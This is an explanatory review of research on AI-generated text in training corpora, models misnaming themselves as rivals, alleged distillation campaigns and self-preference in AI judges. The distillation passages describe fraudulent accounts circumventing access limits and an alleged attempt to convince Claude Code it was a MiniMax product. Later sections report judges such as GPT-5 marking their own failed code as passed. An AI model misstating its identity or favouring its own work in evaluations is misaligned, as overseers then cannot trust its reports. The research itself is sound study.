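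Articles and forum posts about models pair a model's name with an opinion, such as that Claude writes better than Gemini, and may or may not quote a few lines of output. They are the most likely source of a generator's reputation.

Developers also use models to generate pretraining text in bulk, including explanations, exercises and new versions of web pages. A machine-written chapter on photosynthesis is unlikely to name the model that wrote it, so training on such text should mostly teach the generator's style.

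Finally, a stronger model can write the example answers for post-training. If it introduces itself by name in some of them, the name enters the training data unless the developer removes it. The new model learns from these examples how an assistant talks about itself, so a few leftover introductions could teach it to use another model's name as its own.

### How much of the web contains AI text

The web-crawl route is the easiest for outsiders to measure. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains in 71 Common Crawl snapshots dating from January 2019 to August 2026. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. Eligible pages had at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. The researchers sampled more heavily from central domains, which have links from many other well-connected domains, and then weighted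 the results to represent all eligible pages.

Two detectors checked the text. Open Pangram, a small language model trained to recognise AI text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages with some English.

Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag differs from the true share. In simplified form:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

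Here p is the true share of pages with AI text, sensitivity is the share of those pages the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages it flags. Suppose a detector flags 25% of all pages and has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Then p = (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%.

Visokay and colleagues measured Open Pangram's false-positive rate on 30 snapshots made before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these flags were errors, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the early pages. It flagged two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged.

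In collections of text known to come from language models, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of the fully generated English texts but only 36.3% of those in other languages. A statistical model then estimated the error rates and the true share of generated text together, allowing the error rates to differ by kind of page.

The result for August 2026 was that about 24% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied widely between kinds of page:

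| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text (%) |
|---|---|
| On the most central domains | 11.6 |
| On the least central domains | 27.5 |
| English only | 32.8 |
| No English | 17.0 |
| .com | 29.5 |
| .org | 14.6 |
| .edu | 6.1 |
| .gov | 5.8 |

The most central group consists of about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites make up most of the least central group. The two least central of the six groups accounted for 78.8% of the total increase since December 2021. The differences between groups mostly remained when the researchers compared pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and domain types.

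The study used two detectors, but its estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram because, in the fitted model, Binoculars was close to chance at separating AI pages from human ones. The figure for pages without English is also less certain than its interval of 15.4% to 18.4% suggests. The estimate of Open Pangram's sensitivity on those pages comes from a single collection, which contains text by models from around 2023 and leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese.

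### From web pages to training text

If a quarter of web pages contain AI text, those pages don't necessarily supply a quarter of a model's training text, because models train on tokens (words or pieces of words) and longer pages contain more of them. For example, if 24 of 100 pages contain AI text and have 300 words each, while the other 76 have 900 words each, the 24 pages supply only 9.5% of the words. The study also counts pages that a person wrote and a model edited the same way as pages that a model wrote entirely.

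Developers discard much of what a crawl collects, which changes the share again. If a filter keeps a share a of the pages with AI text and a share h of the human pages, the new share is

0.24a / (0.24a + 0.76h)

A filter that removes thin pages from obscure sites might keep 25% of the AI pages and 50% of the human ones. This would reduce the share of AI pages from 24% to about 14%. A filter that selects fluent, well-organised prose might instead keep 50% of the AI pages and 25% of the human ones, which would raise the share from 24% to about 39%.

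The share also depends on which sources a developer chooses. A developer who uses only English pages starts from 32.8% instead of 24%, but one who combines many years of crawls adds pages from before ChatGPT. Adding books and code changes the mix further. Common Crawl also misses pages behind logins and many big social media platforms, where people may discuss models a lot. Outsiders can't turn the 24% into a share of a particular judge's training data without the developer's final list of sources.

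### Which models wrote it

Even knowing the exact share of AI-generated text in training data wouldn't show whether GPT or Claude had written more of it than other models. For English pages, Open Pangram classifies text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, and Binoculars only measures how predictable the text is. The texts used to estimate the detectors' sensitivity included output from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, but all of it counted as AI text, regardless of which model wrote it.

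There seems to be no published estimate of how much web text each generator wrote, though newer models can often tell which developer's model wrote a given text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then tried to name the developer behind each text, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for about 98%. In the 2025 test by Bai and colleagues, models barely beat chance even with ten names to choose from.

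The evaluators did much worse on the other eight developers. Fable named the right developer for 35% of their texts, Opus for 20% and Argon for 12%. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash almost never did, and mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers who used these models to survey the web would therefore overestimate how much text GPT and Claude had written.

Some of the mistakes may still be evidence about training. Fable, Opus and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. An evaluator may guess a famous name when it doesn't recognise a new model. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where open models' texts were attributed to Claude, because the evaluators found few of Claude's typical traits in those texts.

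Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three evaluators found Claude's dry wit in these models' texts, and Argon also noted Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes. The evaluators found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable had also attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, an earlier release, to its developer, Moonshot. A separate statistical analysis of writing style found the same shift towards Claude, so the evaluators' unfamiliarity with new models can't be the whole explanation. The shift is consistent with training on Claude's answers, which could have this effect even if the answers never mentioned Claude's name.

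### Models that give another company's name

Sometimes the generator's name gets into the training data too, and a model introduces itself as a competitor's product. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such mistakes, put 77 questions about identity to 27 models and reported that seven of them (25.93%) showed "identity confusion". The term covered false claims about a model's maker, abilities or background, and those about the maker were the most common. The count is slightly uncertain because the paper's text lists two affected closed models and a table lists three.

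Li and colleagues attributed models' false claims to be other models to hallucination, the tendency to produce false statements, rather than copying. They compared how often the models used nouns, verbs and other word classes. Versions of the same model had similar patterns, while the confused models differed from the models they claimed to be. This is reasonable evidence that the confused models weren't renamed copies, but it can't rule out training on another model's outputs. A model could learn the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from chat logs and still use its own mix of nouns and verbs.

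Two cases that Li and colleagues collected suggest other influences. Google's Gemini Pro had identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese, which may reflect which names are common in Chinese text. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had given a user a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek said that common training datasets contain such links. By the time of the study, Spark answered every identity question with the same correct introduction, so a developer can evidently fix the answer quickly.

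Later studies found more cases of models misnaming themselves. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used prompts designed to get around models' usual answers, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were each more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were the other model. Four reasoning models did much better, naming the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

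Some models still misidentified their developer in 2026. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) questioned models adversarially and found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The best-known case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian-language news report, describes a screenshot in which the model identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. A single screenshot could reflect a rare slip or a hidden instruction, but according to the report, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed many of the model's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them.

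### Developers' statements about distillation

Anthropic had accused Moonshot before K3 came out. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Training on that many exchanges could change a model's style, since about 3,000 ChatGPT conversations had been enough to transform the answers of a small LLaMA model. Desai and colleagues report that Anthropic later made similar accusations against Zhipu and Alibaba. Zhipu makes GLM, which called itself Claude in half of its answers to Bai and colleagues.

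The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had gotten around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* reports the agencies' claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* adds that Moonshot sought material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would mean the data was used in post-training.

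The agencies also alleged that MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, Claude's answers could reach the training set with MiniMax's name on them, and the new model would learn Claude's habits without learning to call itself Claude.

These are accusations by competitors and by one government. TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier ones. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time had passed between the two launches (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). That objection is weaker for style, which takes far less data to change, and it doesn't apply to earlier Claude models. The evidence about xAI is firmer, because Elon Musk, who heads the company, testified in court that it had "partly"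 distilled OpenAI's models.

### What a wrong name proves

A model giving the wrong name for itself is evidence of distillation only to the extent that distilled models do this more often than other models. If 40% of distilled models and 20% of other models wrongly called themselves Claude or ChatGPT, such a claim would double the odds that a model was distilled. The real rates are unknown because outsiders seldom know for certain which models were distilled.

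A model may misidentify itself for reasons other than distillation. It may have learned the wrong name from chat logs or articles in a web crawl, or it may guess that an AI assistant is probably one of the famous ones. Such a guess is a more natural explanation than distillation for the false claims by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because their developers already had strong models of their own. Most false claims name the leading developers, but this is consistent with both distillation and the other causes, because those developers' models are the most worth copying and their names appear most often on the web.

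A model's correct answer about its own identity is even weaker evidence of what it was trained on. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* describes Phi-4 as designed for distillation from GPT, yet the model didn't have the highest score for identity confusion. The paper infers that its developers had cleaned the identity data. When Bai and colleagues asked Kimi K2 who it was, it named its own model family every time. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot trained it on GPT-4o data, that training didn't show in those answers.

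When a model identifies itself by the wrong name, that also does not show that it rates the named generator highly. The sentence "I am Claude" contains no praise, so training on it alone teaches a model what to call the speaker, not that Claude is good. The wrong name could still affect how the model judges texts. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to texts labelled as their own, so a model that identifies itself as Claude might give higher scores to texts labelled "Claude". No experiment has tested this.

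Questions unrelated to identity may be a better test of where a model comes from. *Forty Questions* (2026) builds on a survey that gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a color", eight times each. Most models gave similar answers, but some repeatedly gave an unusual one, such as "petrichor" where the others said "lavender". These unusual answers can be used to identify models. They matched 92 of 96 online services to the models those services claimed to offer, and one of the four exceptions was found to be running a different model. So when a service's model gives a name other than the advertised one, that name may be correct.

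The same method can test whether one company's model derives from another's. Articles about Claude are unlikely to mention the one-word answers it gives most often, so Claude's fame alone would not easily explain why a rival model shared them. The rival might still have learned some of them from unlabelled Claude text on the web.

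## Counting names and phrases in a corpus to test for bias

Bai and colleagues suggested that models name GPT and Claude so often because those generators are common in training data. To test this, researchers need a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

Researchers could count names and phrases in that data, then have the same model guess authors and score texts. Each count should predict a different result:

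| Count in the training data | Result it should predict |
|---|---|
| A generator's name | How often the model names it as the author |
| The generator's typical phrases close to its name | How often those guesses are right |
| Praise and criticism close to the name | How much the name changes a text's score |
| The generator's typical phrases, with or without its name | How far the model overrates its unsigned texts |

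The last result also requires human ratings of the same texts.

### Counting names

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts exact phrases in 5 trillion tokens of public text. It keeps a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there, as in a dictionary. All copies of a phrase are next to each other, so the engine only has to find the first and the last to count them. A count in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is.

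Names are harder to count than phrases. "Claude" is also a person's name, "Gemini" is a star sign, and "GPT" can refer to a way of dividing up a hard disk. Models also have aliases, so an article about Claude may mention only "Sonnet" or "Opus". A search for "GPT-4" can also pick up "GPT-4o" and "GPT-4.1". Infini-gram can search for documents that contain "Claude" and either "Anthropic" or "chatbot". This would exclude most articles about Claude Monet, but also a forum post whose only mention of the model is "I asked Claude".

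Checking a sample of matches by hand gives a better estimate than the raw count. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this in *What's In My Big Data?* when they searched ten corpora for phone numbers. They found 14.7 million matches in one collection of image captions, but only 7% of those they checked were phone numbers, so they reduced the estimate to about 1 million. If a search for "Claude" found a million matches and 30 of 100 sampled ones were about the model, the estimate would be 300,000. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 220,000 to 400,000.

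Old web pages offer a second check, as they did for the AI-text detectors that Visokay and colleagues used. Anthropic released Claude in 2023, so any "Claude" in a 2021 crawl must refer to something else. If the name appeared on 40 pages per million in 2021 and on 65 per million in a later crawl, roughly 25 per million would probably be about the model. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), which audits Slovak web text, describes a tool suited to this comparison that gives an AI agent the rate of matching documents in each crawl.

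Duplicates can also distort the counts. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, and one text appeared 213,922 times. Researchers should use the final training data rather than the raw crawl, so that they count the copies the model trained on.

Filtering can change a name's associations as well as its frequency. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and a smaller version limited to educational pages. In the full corpus, religious words often appeared in phrases about dating, such as "christian dating". The educational version had more associations related to history and health, such as between "man" and "king".

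The corpus must also be recent enough. RedPajama and the Pile, another popular corpus, both end before April 2023, so they can't contain anything about GPT-5 and probably contain very little about Claude.

### Counting praise and typical phrases

Researchers could measure a name's reputation by adapting a method that Elazar and colleagues used for words about gender, religion and race. A program scored how positive or negative each sentence containing such a word was, and the researchers averaged the scores. Most averages were neutral or slightly positive. An earlier analysis of the Pile had found slightly negative averages for most terms, but it scored only the words that most often appeared with each term. Elazar and colleagues think this probably explains why the results differed.

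Results for generator names could depend just as much on the method, so a study should choose its measure before looking at the results. Comparisons are a particular problem for programs that give each sentence a single score. "Claude writes better than Gemini" praises one model and criticises the other, but such a program would give both models the same score.

To find a generator's typical phrases, researchers could give several generators the same prompts and look for phrases that one uses far more than the others. Bai and colleagues did this for "not merely", which GPT-5 had wrongly linked to Claude. With an open model, researchers could also search its training data for documents that contain both "Claude" and "not merely". If there were almost none, the model would be unlikely to have learned the link from that data.

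*FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online report on the corpus of that name, uses marker words as a rough measure of AI text. The developers wondered whether recent crawls produced better models partly because they contained more AI text. The measure rose steeply in recent crawls, according to a passage quoted in verylazyminer's MetaFilter thread on the report. The developers warned that the rise was not enough to conclude that AI text had improved the data.

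Marker words can't easily show which generator wrote a text, because people and several generators use the same ones. A marker word's count in a corpus also depends on how often each generator uses it, which can change between versions. If a new version of GPT stopped using a marker word, the count could fall even while the amount of GPT text on the web rose.

Exact search also misses phrases whose wording varies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this problem with OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output to its training data. In code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace still matched pieces of 7 tokens well. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source first or near the top, because each new variable name broke a long match into short ones that appeared in many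 files. An exact search for "not merely X but Y" has a similar problem, which a pattern that allows any words in place of X and Y can solve.

### Tracing an answer to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows where a model may have learned a piece of wording. It finds the longest pieces of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, gives priority to those that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each. For one OLMo model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the 1.6 billion used in post-training. If OLMo claimed that Claude often uses a certain phrase, the tool might find a training document with the same claim.

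OLMoTrace can't replace the counts, because it shows only a few documents and may leave out a short, common name. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. The model might have given the same answer without it.

### What a frequent name can explain

An invented example shows how frequency could affect a guess. Suppose model B, which is obscure, wrote a text whose style favours B over the famous model A by 5 to 1. A's name is 50 times as common as B's in the guesser's training data, and the guesser uses this frequency as its prior, its estimate before reading the text. Then:

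odds of A over B = 50 × 1/5 = 10

The guesser therefore arrives at odds of 10 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 91%. If it always gives the more likely name, it will name A every time it sees such a text. A preference in the odds can become an almost total preference in the answers, like the 97.7% of attributions that went to GPT and Claude. The guesser's mistake is using the wrong prior. If A and B had written equal numbers of texts, it should have started from odds of 1 to 1 and arrived at 5 to 1 in favor of B.

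A model might give frequency less weight. If its prior used the square root of the frequency ratio, the odds would be about 7.1 × 1/5, or 1.4 to 1 in favor of A. Researchers could estimate this weight by comparing name counts with attributions.

Longer texts provide another test because they should contain more evidence of style. If each 100 words independently favoured B by 5 to 1, 500 words would favour B by 3,125 to 1, far more than enough to overcome the prior. Real clues overlap, but longer texts should still weaken the preference for famous names. In Bai and colleagues' results, that preference was slightly stronger on the long texts. Either the models couldn't use the extra clues, or something other than frequency affected their guesses, such as a tendency to attribute good writing to top models.

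Frequency raises A's score only if the judge also associates A's name with quality or rewards A's style for itself. Suppose the judge adds half a point whenever it attributes a text to A. In the example, B's text gets an average bonus of 0.91 × 0.5, or about 0.45 points. If A's own texts favour A by 5 to 1 in style, the odds for them are 250 to 1, so they get almost the full 0.5. A's advantage is only about 0.04 points, because B gets nearly the same undeserved bonus.

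A strong tendency to name A could therefore raise almost every text's score without giving A's texts much advantage. If the judge doesn't associate A's name with quality, the bonus is zero, however common the name is. A large advantage for A's unsigned texts would more likely come from their style.

### Evidence that frequency affects answers

Elazar and colleagues cite two studies that link frequency in training data to models' performance. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found a high correlation between how often a term appears in the data and how well models reason with it. McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that models often perform better on frequent material.

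In Infini-gram, Liu and colleagues tested how well counts from the Pile alone predict word choice in human-written documents. For each token, they found the longest run of preceding tokens that also appeared in the Pile, then counted what came after it there. This gave the actual next token a probability above 50% in 47% of cases, and in over 75% of cases when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. How many times the run appeared in the Pile made little difference.

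Text generated by larger models tended to match the Pile's continuations more often than text by smaller models. This fits the idea that models reproduce patterns from their training data. However, the evidence is indirect for the Llama 2 models tested, because their training data is unknown.

These findings make it plausible that a model would guess a common name when it is unsure who wrote a text. They are weaker evidence about how it scores texts, because a model can reason well with a common term without rating it highly.

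### Why correlation is not enough

Even if the counts in an open corpus correlated closely with a model's attributions and scores, the counts might not be the cause. People write more about good models, praise them more and post more of their output, so a judge that scored answers only on quality would also give higher scores to models with higher counts. Distillation could produce the same correlation if a developer trained the judge on GPT's answers because GPT was popular. The judge's preference for GPT's style might then come entirely from post-training.

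The number of generators is also small. With ten names, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and GPT and Claude alone could account for most of it. Adding more texts wouldn't solve this, because there would still be only ten names.

Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an answer, could in principle help. Liu and colleagues, in *OLMoTrace*, consider them impractical for trillions of tokens because they need so much computing power.

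### A controlled training run

A better test would be to train several models on data that differs only in what it contains about the generators. FineWeb's developers chose their filters this way, training models on versions of the corpus that differed by one processing step and comparing the models' benchmark scores.

To test for bias, researchers could start with web pages from before 2022, which contain very little AI text. They would take two real generators whose answers human raters liked equally and give them invented names, such as Velmo and Tarrick. Every version of the data would contain the same few signed samples, so that the model could learn each generator's style. The rest of the added text would differ:

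- The control version mentions both names equally often, in neutral terms, and contains equal amounts of their unsigned text.
- The frequency version mentions Velmo 50 times as often, still in neutral terms.
- The praise version mentions both names equally often but praises Velmo.
- The style version keeps the mentions equal and neutral but contains far more unsigned text by Velmo.

All versions would have the same length, and each model would get the same post-training. The researchers would repeat the runs with the two names exchanged, in case one name sounds better. They would then ask each model to guess authors and to score texts under both names, as well as unsigned texts.

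If frequency affects only attribution, the frequency version should make the model name Velmo as the source more often without changing the scores it gives. The praise version should raise the scores of texts labelled "Velmo", and the style version should raise the scores of Velmo's unsigned texts. If the frequency version also raised scores, a model could come to favour a name just because it appears often.

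Such effects might be hard to detect. The three filters chosen for FineWeb removed about 22% of the tokens but improved the overall benchmark score by only about 1%. Separating an effect of that size from chance would take several training runs per version. The FineWeb tests also used small models without post-training. One of the larger runs trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, and a model of that size might be too weak to judge texts reliably.

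Fine-tuning an existing model would take less compute. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and look for questions it answers correctly only afterwards. A similar study could fine-tune a judge on articles about Velmo and compare its scores before and after. But a model might respond more strongly to a concentrated set of articles at the end of training than to the same articles scattered across a web crawl. So a change in the judge's scores would show that such articles can cause a bias, but not that ordinary web data caused the bias in existing judges.

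## Whether judges reward text that is familiar to them

Judges might favour GPT's or Claude's style simply because it is familiar. The proposed explanation is that a style becomes common in the training data, so text in that style is easier for the judge to predict, and the judge gives higher scores to text that is easier to predict. Most of the evidence concerns the last step.

### Measuring familiarity

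Perplexity, which is lower for text that a model finds easier to predict, has this formula for a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Suppose a judge gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The judge's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A phrase with the probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/16 has a perplexity of 8.

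Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text, because it generated that text by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability.

If judges reward low perplexity, self-preference is a special case of a wider bias toward familiar text. Suppose each doubling of perplexity lowers a text's score by half a point. Judges B, C and D each have a perplexity of 4 on their own text and 8 on one another's. Generator A is famous, and so much of its text is on the web that all three judges have a perplexity of 4 on it too. B then scores its own text half a point higher than C and D do, which is self-preference. A's text loses no points with any of the three judges, so its average score is a third of a point higher than B's. The judges therefore share a preference for A, even if none of them can tell who wrote what.

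### The comparison with human votes

Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that familiarity explains self-preference. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) credits two other 2024 studies with similar findings: Ohi and colleagues described a "likelihood bias", and Stureborg and colleagues described a "familiarity bias".

Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference in eight models, using human votes from a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. They adapted a definition of fairness called equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to be equally accurate for deserving members of different groups. Here the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers:

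bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when humans prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when humans prefer that one)

GPT-4 had the highest bias value, at 0.52. It agreed with humans in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 cases (about 42%) where they preferred the other answer. The bias value is the difference between these two rates. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also showed clear bias, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna-7B had values closer to zero, and OASST-Pythia, Dolly and StableLM had negative values.

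Errors in the human votes can inflate this measure for a strong model. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and the voters pick the wrong answer one time in ten. They will choose GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs and the other answer in 18. A perfect judge would agree with them in 81 of the 82 pairs but only 9 of the 18, which gives a measured bias of 0.49 without any self-preference. GPT-4 won 88% of the pairs in the data, so voting errors could account for much of its 0.52. For a judge whose answers usually lose, the same errors would make the measure negative.

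The researchers then computed each judge's perplexity on both answers in a pair, given the user's question. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the humans chose the first answer. Most of the six judges clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity. StableLM was an exception, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Dolly was another. The tendency was stronger in Koala, OASST-Pythia and the two Vicuna models than in humans.

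These four judges responded to perplexity in about the same way whether or not one of the answers was their own. All six judges had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on others'. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also responded to perplexity more strongly than humans did, which can't be self-preference because none of the answers they compared was their own.

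However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the familiarity explanation remains untested for the judge with the largest bias. OASST-Pythia also fits the explanation poorly. It favoured low-perplexity text and had low perplexity on its own answers, yet its measured self-preference was negative.

### Comparing texts of similar perplexity

If familiarity explains self-preference, a judge should stop favouring its own text once the other texts are equally familiar. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that decide whether an answer meets one criterion at a time, such as containing no commas.

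Twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5 families served as both generators and judges. Of the three benchmarks, IFEval tests whether models follow instructions and LiveCodeBench tests code, and a program can check the criteria in both. HealthBench has medical conversations and more subjective criteria, so the standard was a majority vote of five models.

For each judge, the researchers calculated

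ratio = share of its own failed criteria that it marks as met ÷ average share for unrelated generators

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's own code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly marked 128 of them (38%) as passed. For unrelated models' code, the average was 1.9%. The ratio between these rates, about 20, was the highest found; a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Part of the difference may not come from favouring familiar text. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code, it could misunderstand it in the same way when it judged the code.

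The perplexity test covered the nine judges with open weights. For each judge, the researchers divided the outputs of all twelve generators into quarters by perplexity. They also divided each judge's own outputs by length, and by whether the judge said it had written them:

| Outputs compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
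| Shortest quarter of the judge's own | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Judge claimed its own output | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Judge did not claim its own output | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

In the quarter of texts that were easiest to predict, the ratio stayed above 1 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61) and HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06). On IFEval, the interval (0.89 to 1.03) included 1. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own texts to give reliable ratios. Pombal and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that perplexity does not account for self-preference.

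The LiveCodeBench result supports that conclusion, but the other two results provide little evidence. Without controlling for perplexity, the nine judges' self-preference ratios average about 1.79 on LiveCodeBench, 1.11 on IFEval and 0.99 on HealthBench, so HealthBench had hardly any average self-preference to explain. On LiveCodeBench and IFEval, the ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter of outputs is smaller than the uncontrolled average, as it would be if familiarity explained part of the effect. This comparison is rough, because the paper may have combined the judges differently. A quarter of all outputs is also a broad group, and the judge's own texts could still be the easiest to predict within it.

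Length mattered most for code, where the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Longer programs may simply be harder to check. The judges overrated their own code only when they claimed to have written it. Recognising a text could cause the bias, but models often claim whatever text they consider good, so a judge that misses the faults in its own program might both claim it and mark it as correct.

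On HealthBench, all nine open judges scored GPT-5's answers lower than the reference panel did, by between 0.35 and 12.5 points out of 100 after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. If GPT's style is common in these judges' training data and judges reward familiar text, they should have scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did. But the low scores may instead reflect judging errors, because GPT-5 had the highest reference score, and judges that make many mistakes tend to underrate the best answers and overrate the worst. These figures also would not show a preference shared by the whole reference panel.

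### Search systems that rank machine-written text higher

Search systems offer another way to study familiarity. They use a retriever to score passages for relevance to a query. Many retrievers use a small language model such as BERT to turn queries and passages into lists of numbers, then compare the lists. Researchers have found that several popular retrievers rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though the two mean nearly the same thing. They call this "source bias".

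Wang and colleagues tested whether low perplexity causes the bias toward model-written text. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and a retriever called ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. Across temperatures, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

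A two-stage regression was then used to remove the influence of a document's content. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a human or a model wrote it. The second stage relates this predicted perplexity to the relevance score. In 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, higher predicted perplexity went with a lower relevance score, as expected, and ten of those 16 results were statistically significant.

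The regression depends on a strong assumption, that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. With two kinds of author, the calculation essentially reduces to

effect = difference in average score ÷ difference in average perplexity

If the rewrites scored 0.6 points higher and had a perplexity 20 points lower, the estimated effect would be −0.03 per point of perplexity. The estimate would be the same if perplexity had no effect on the retriever's scores and the rewrites scored higher because their sentences were clearer. The results are therefore consistent with perplexity affecting the scores, but they can't separate its effect from that of everything else that rewriting changes.

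Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, made a more direct comparison by measuring perplexity with each retriever's own network, whereas Wang and colleagues had used a standard BERT model. They checked how often the passage with lower perplexity got the higher score in pairs of human-written and machine-written passages with the same meaning. If retrievers rewarded low perplexity, this should happen much more than half the time, but the rates were near or below 50%. For the retriever Contriever, tested on scientific claims, the rate was 42.2% before training on labelled search results and 46.1% after.

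This weakens the perplexity explanation, though the measurement has a flaw. To measure perplexity, the researchers attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to a network that had since been trained for search. The two parts may no longer work well together, and a noisy measure of perplexity would push the rate towards 50%.

Training on search results seems to matter more. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant favoured machine-written text on every dataset, while the others had mixed preferences. Training three of the others on MS MARCO, a large set of labelled search results, shifted their preferences towards machine-written text.

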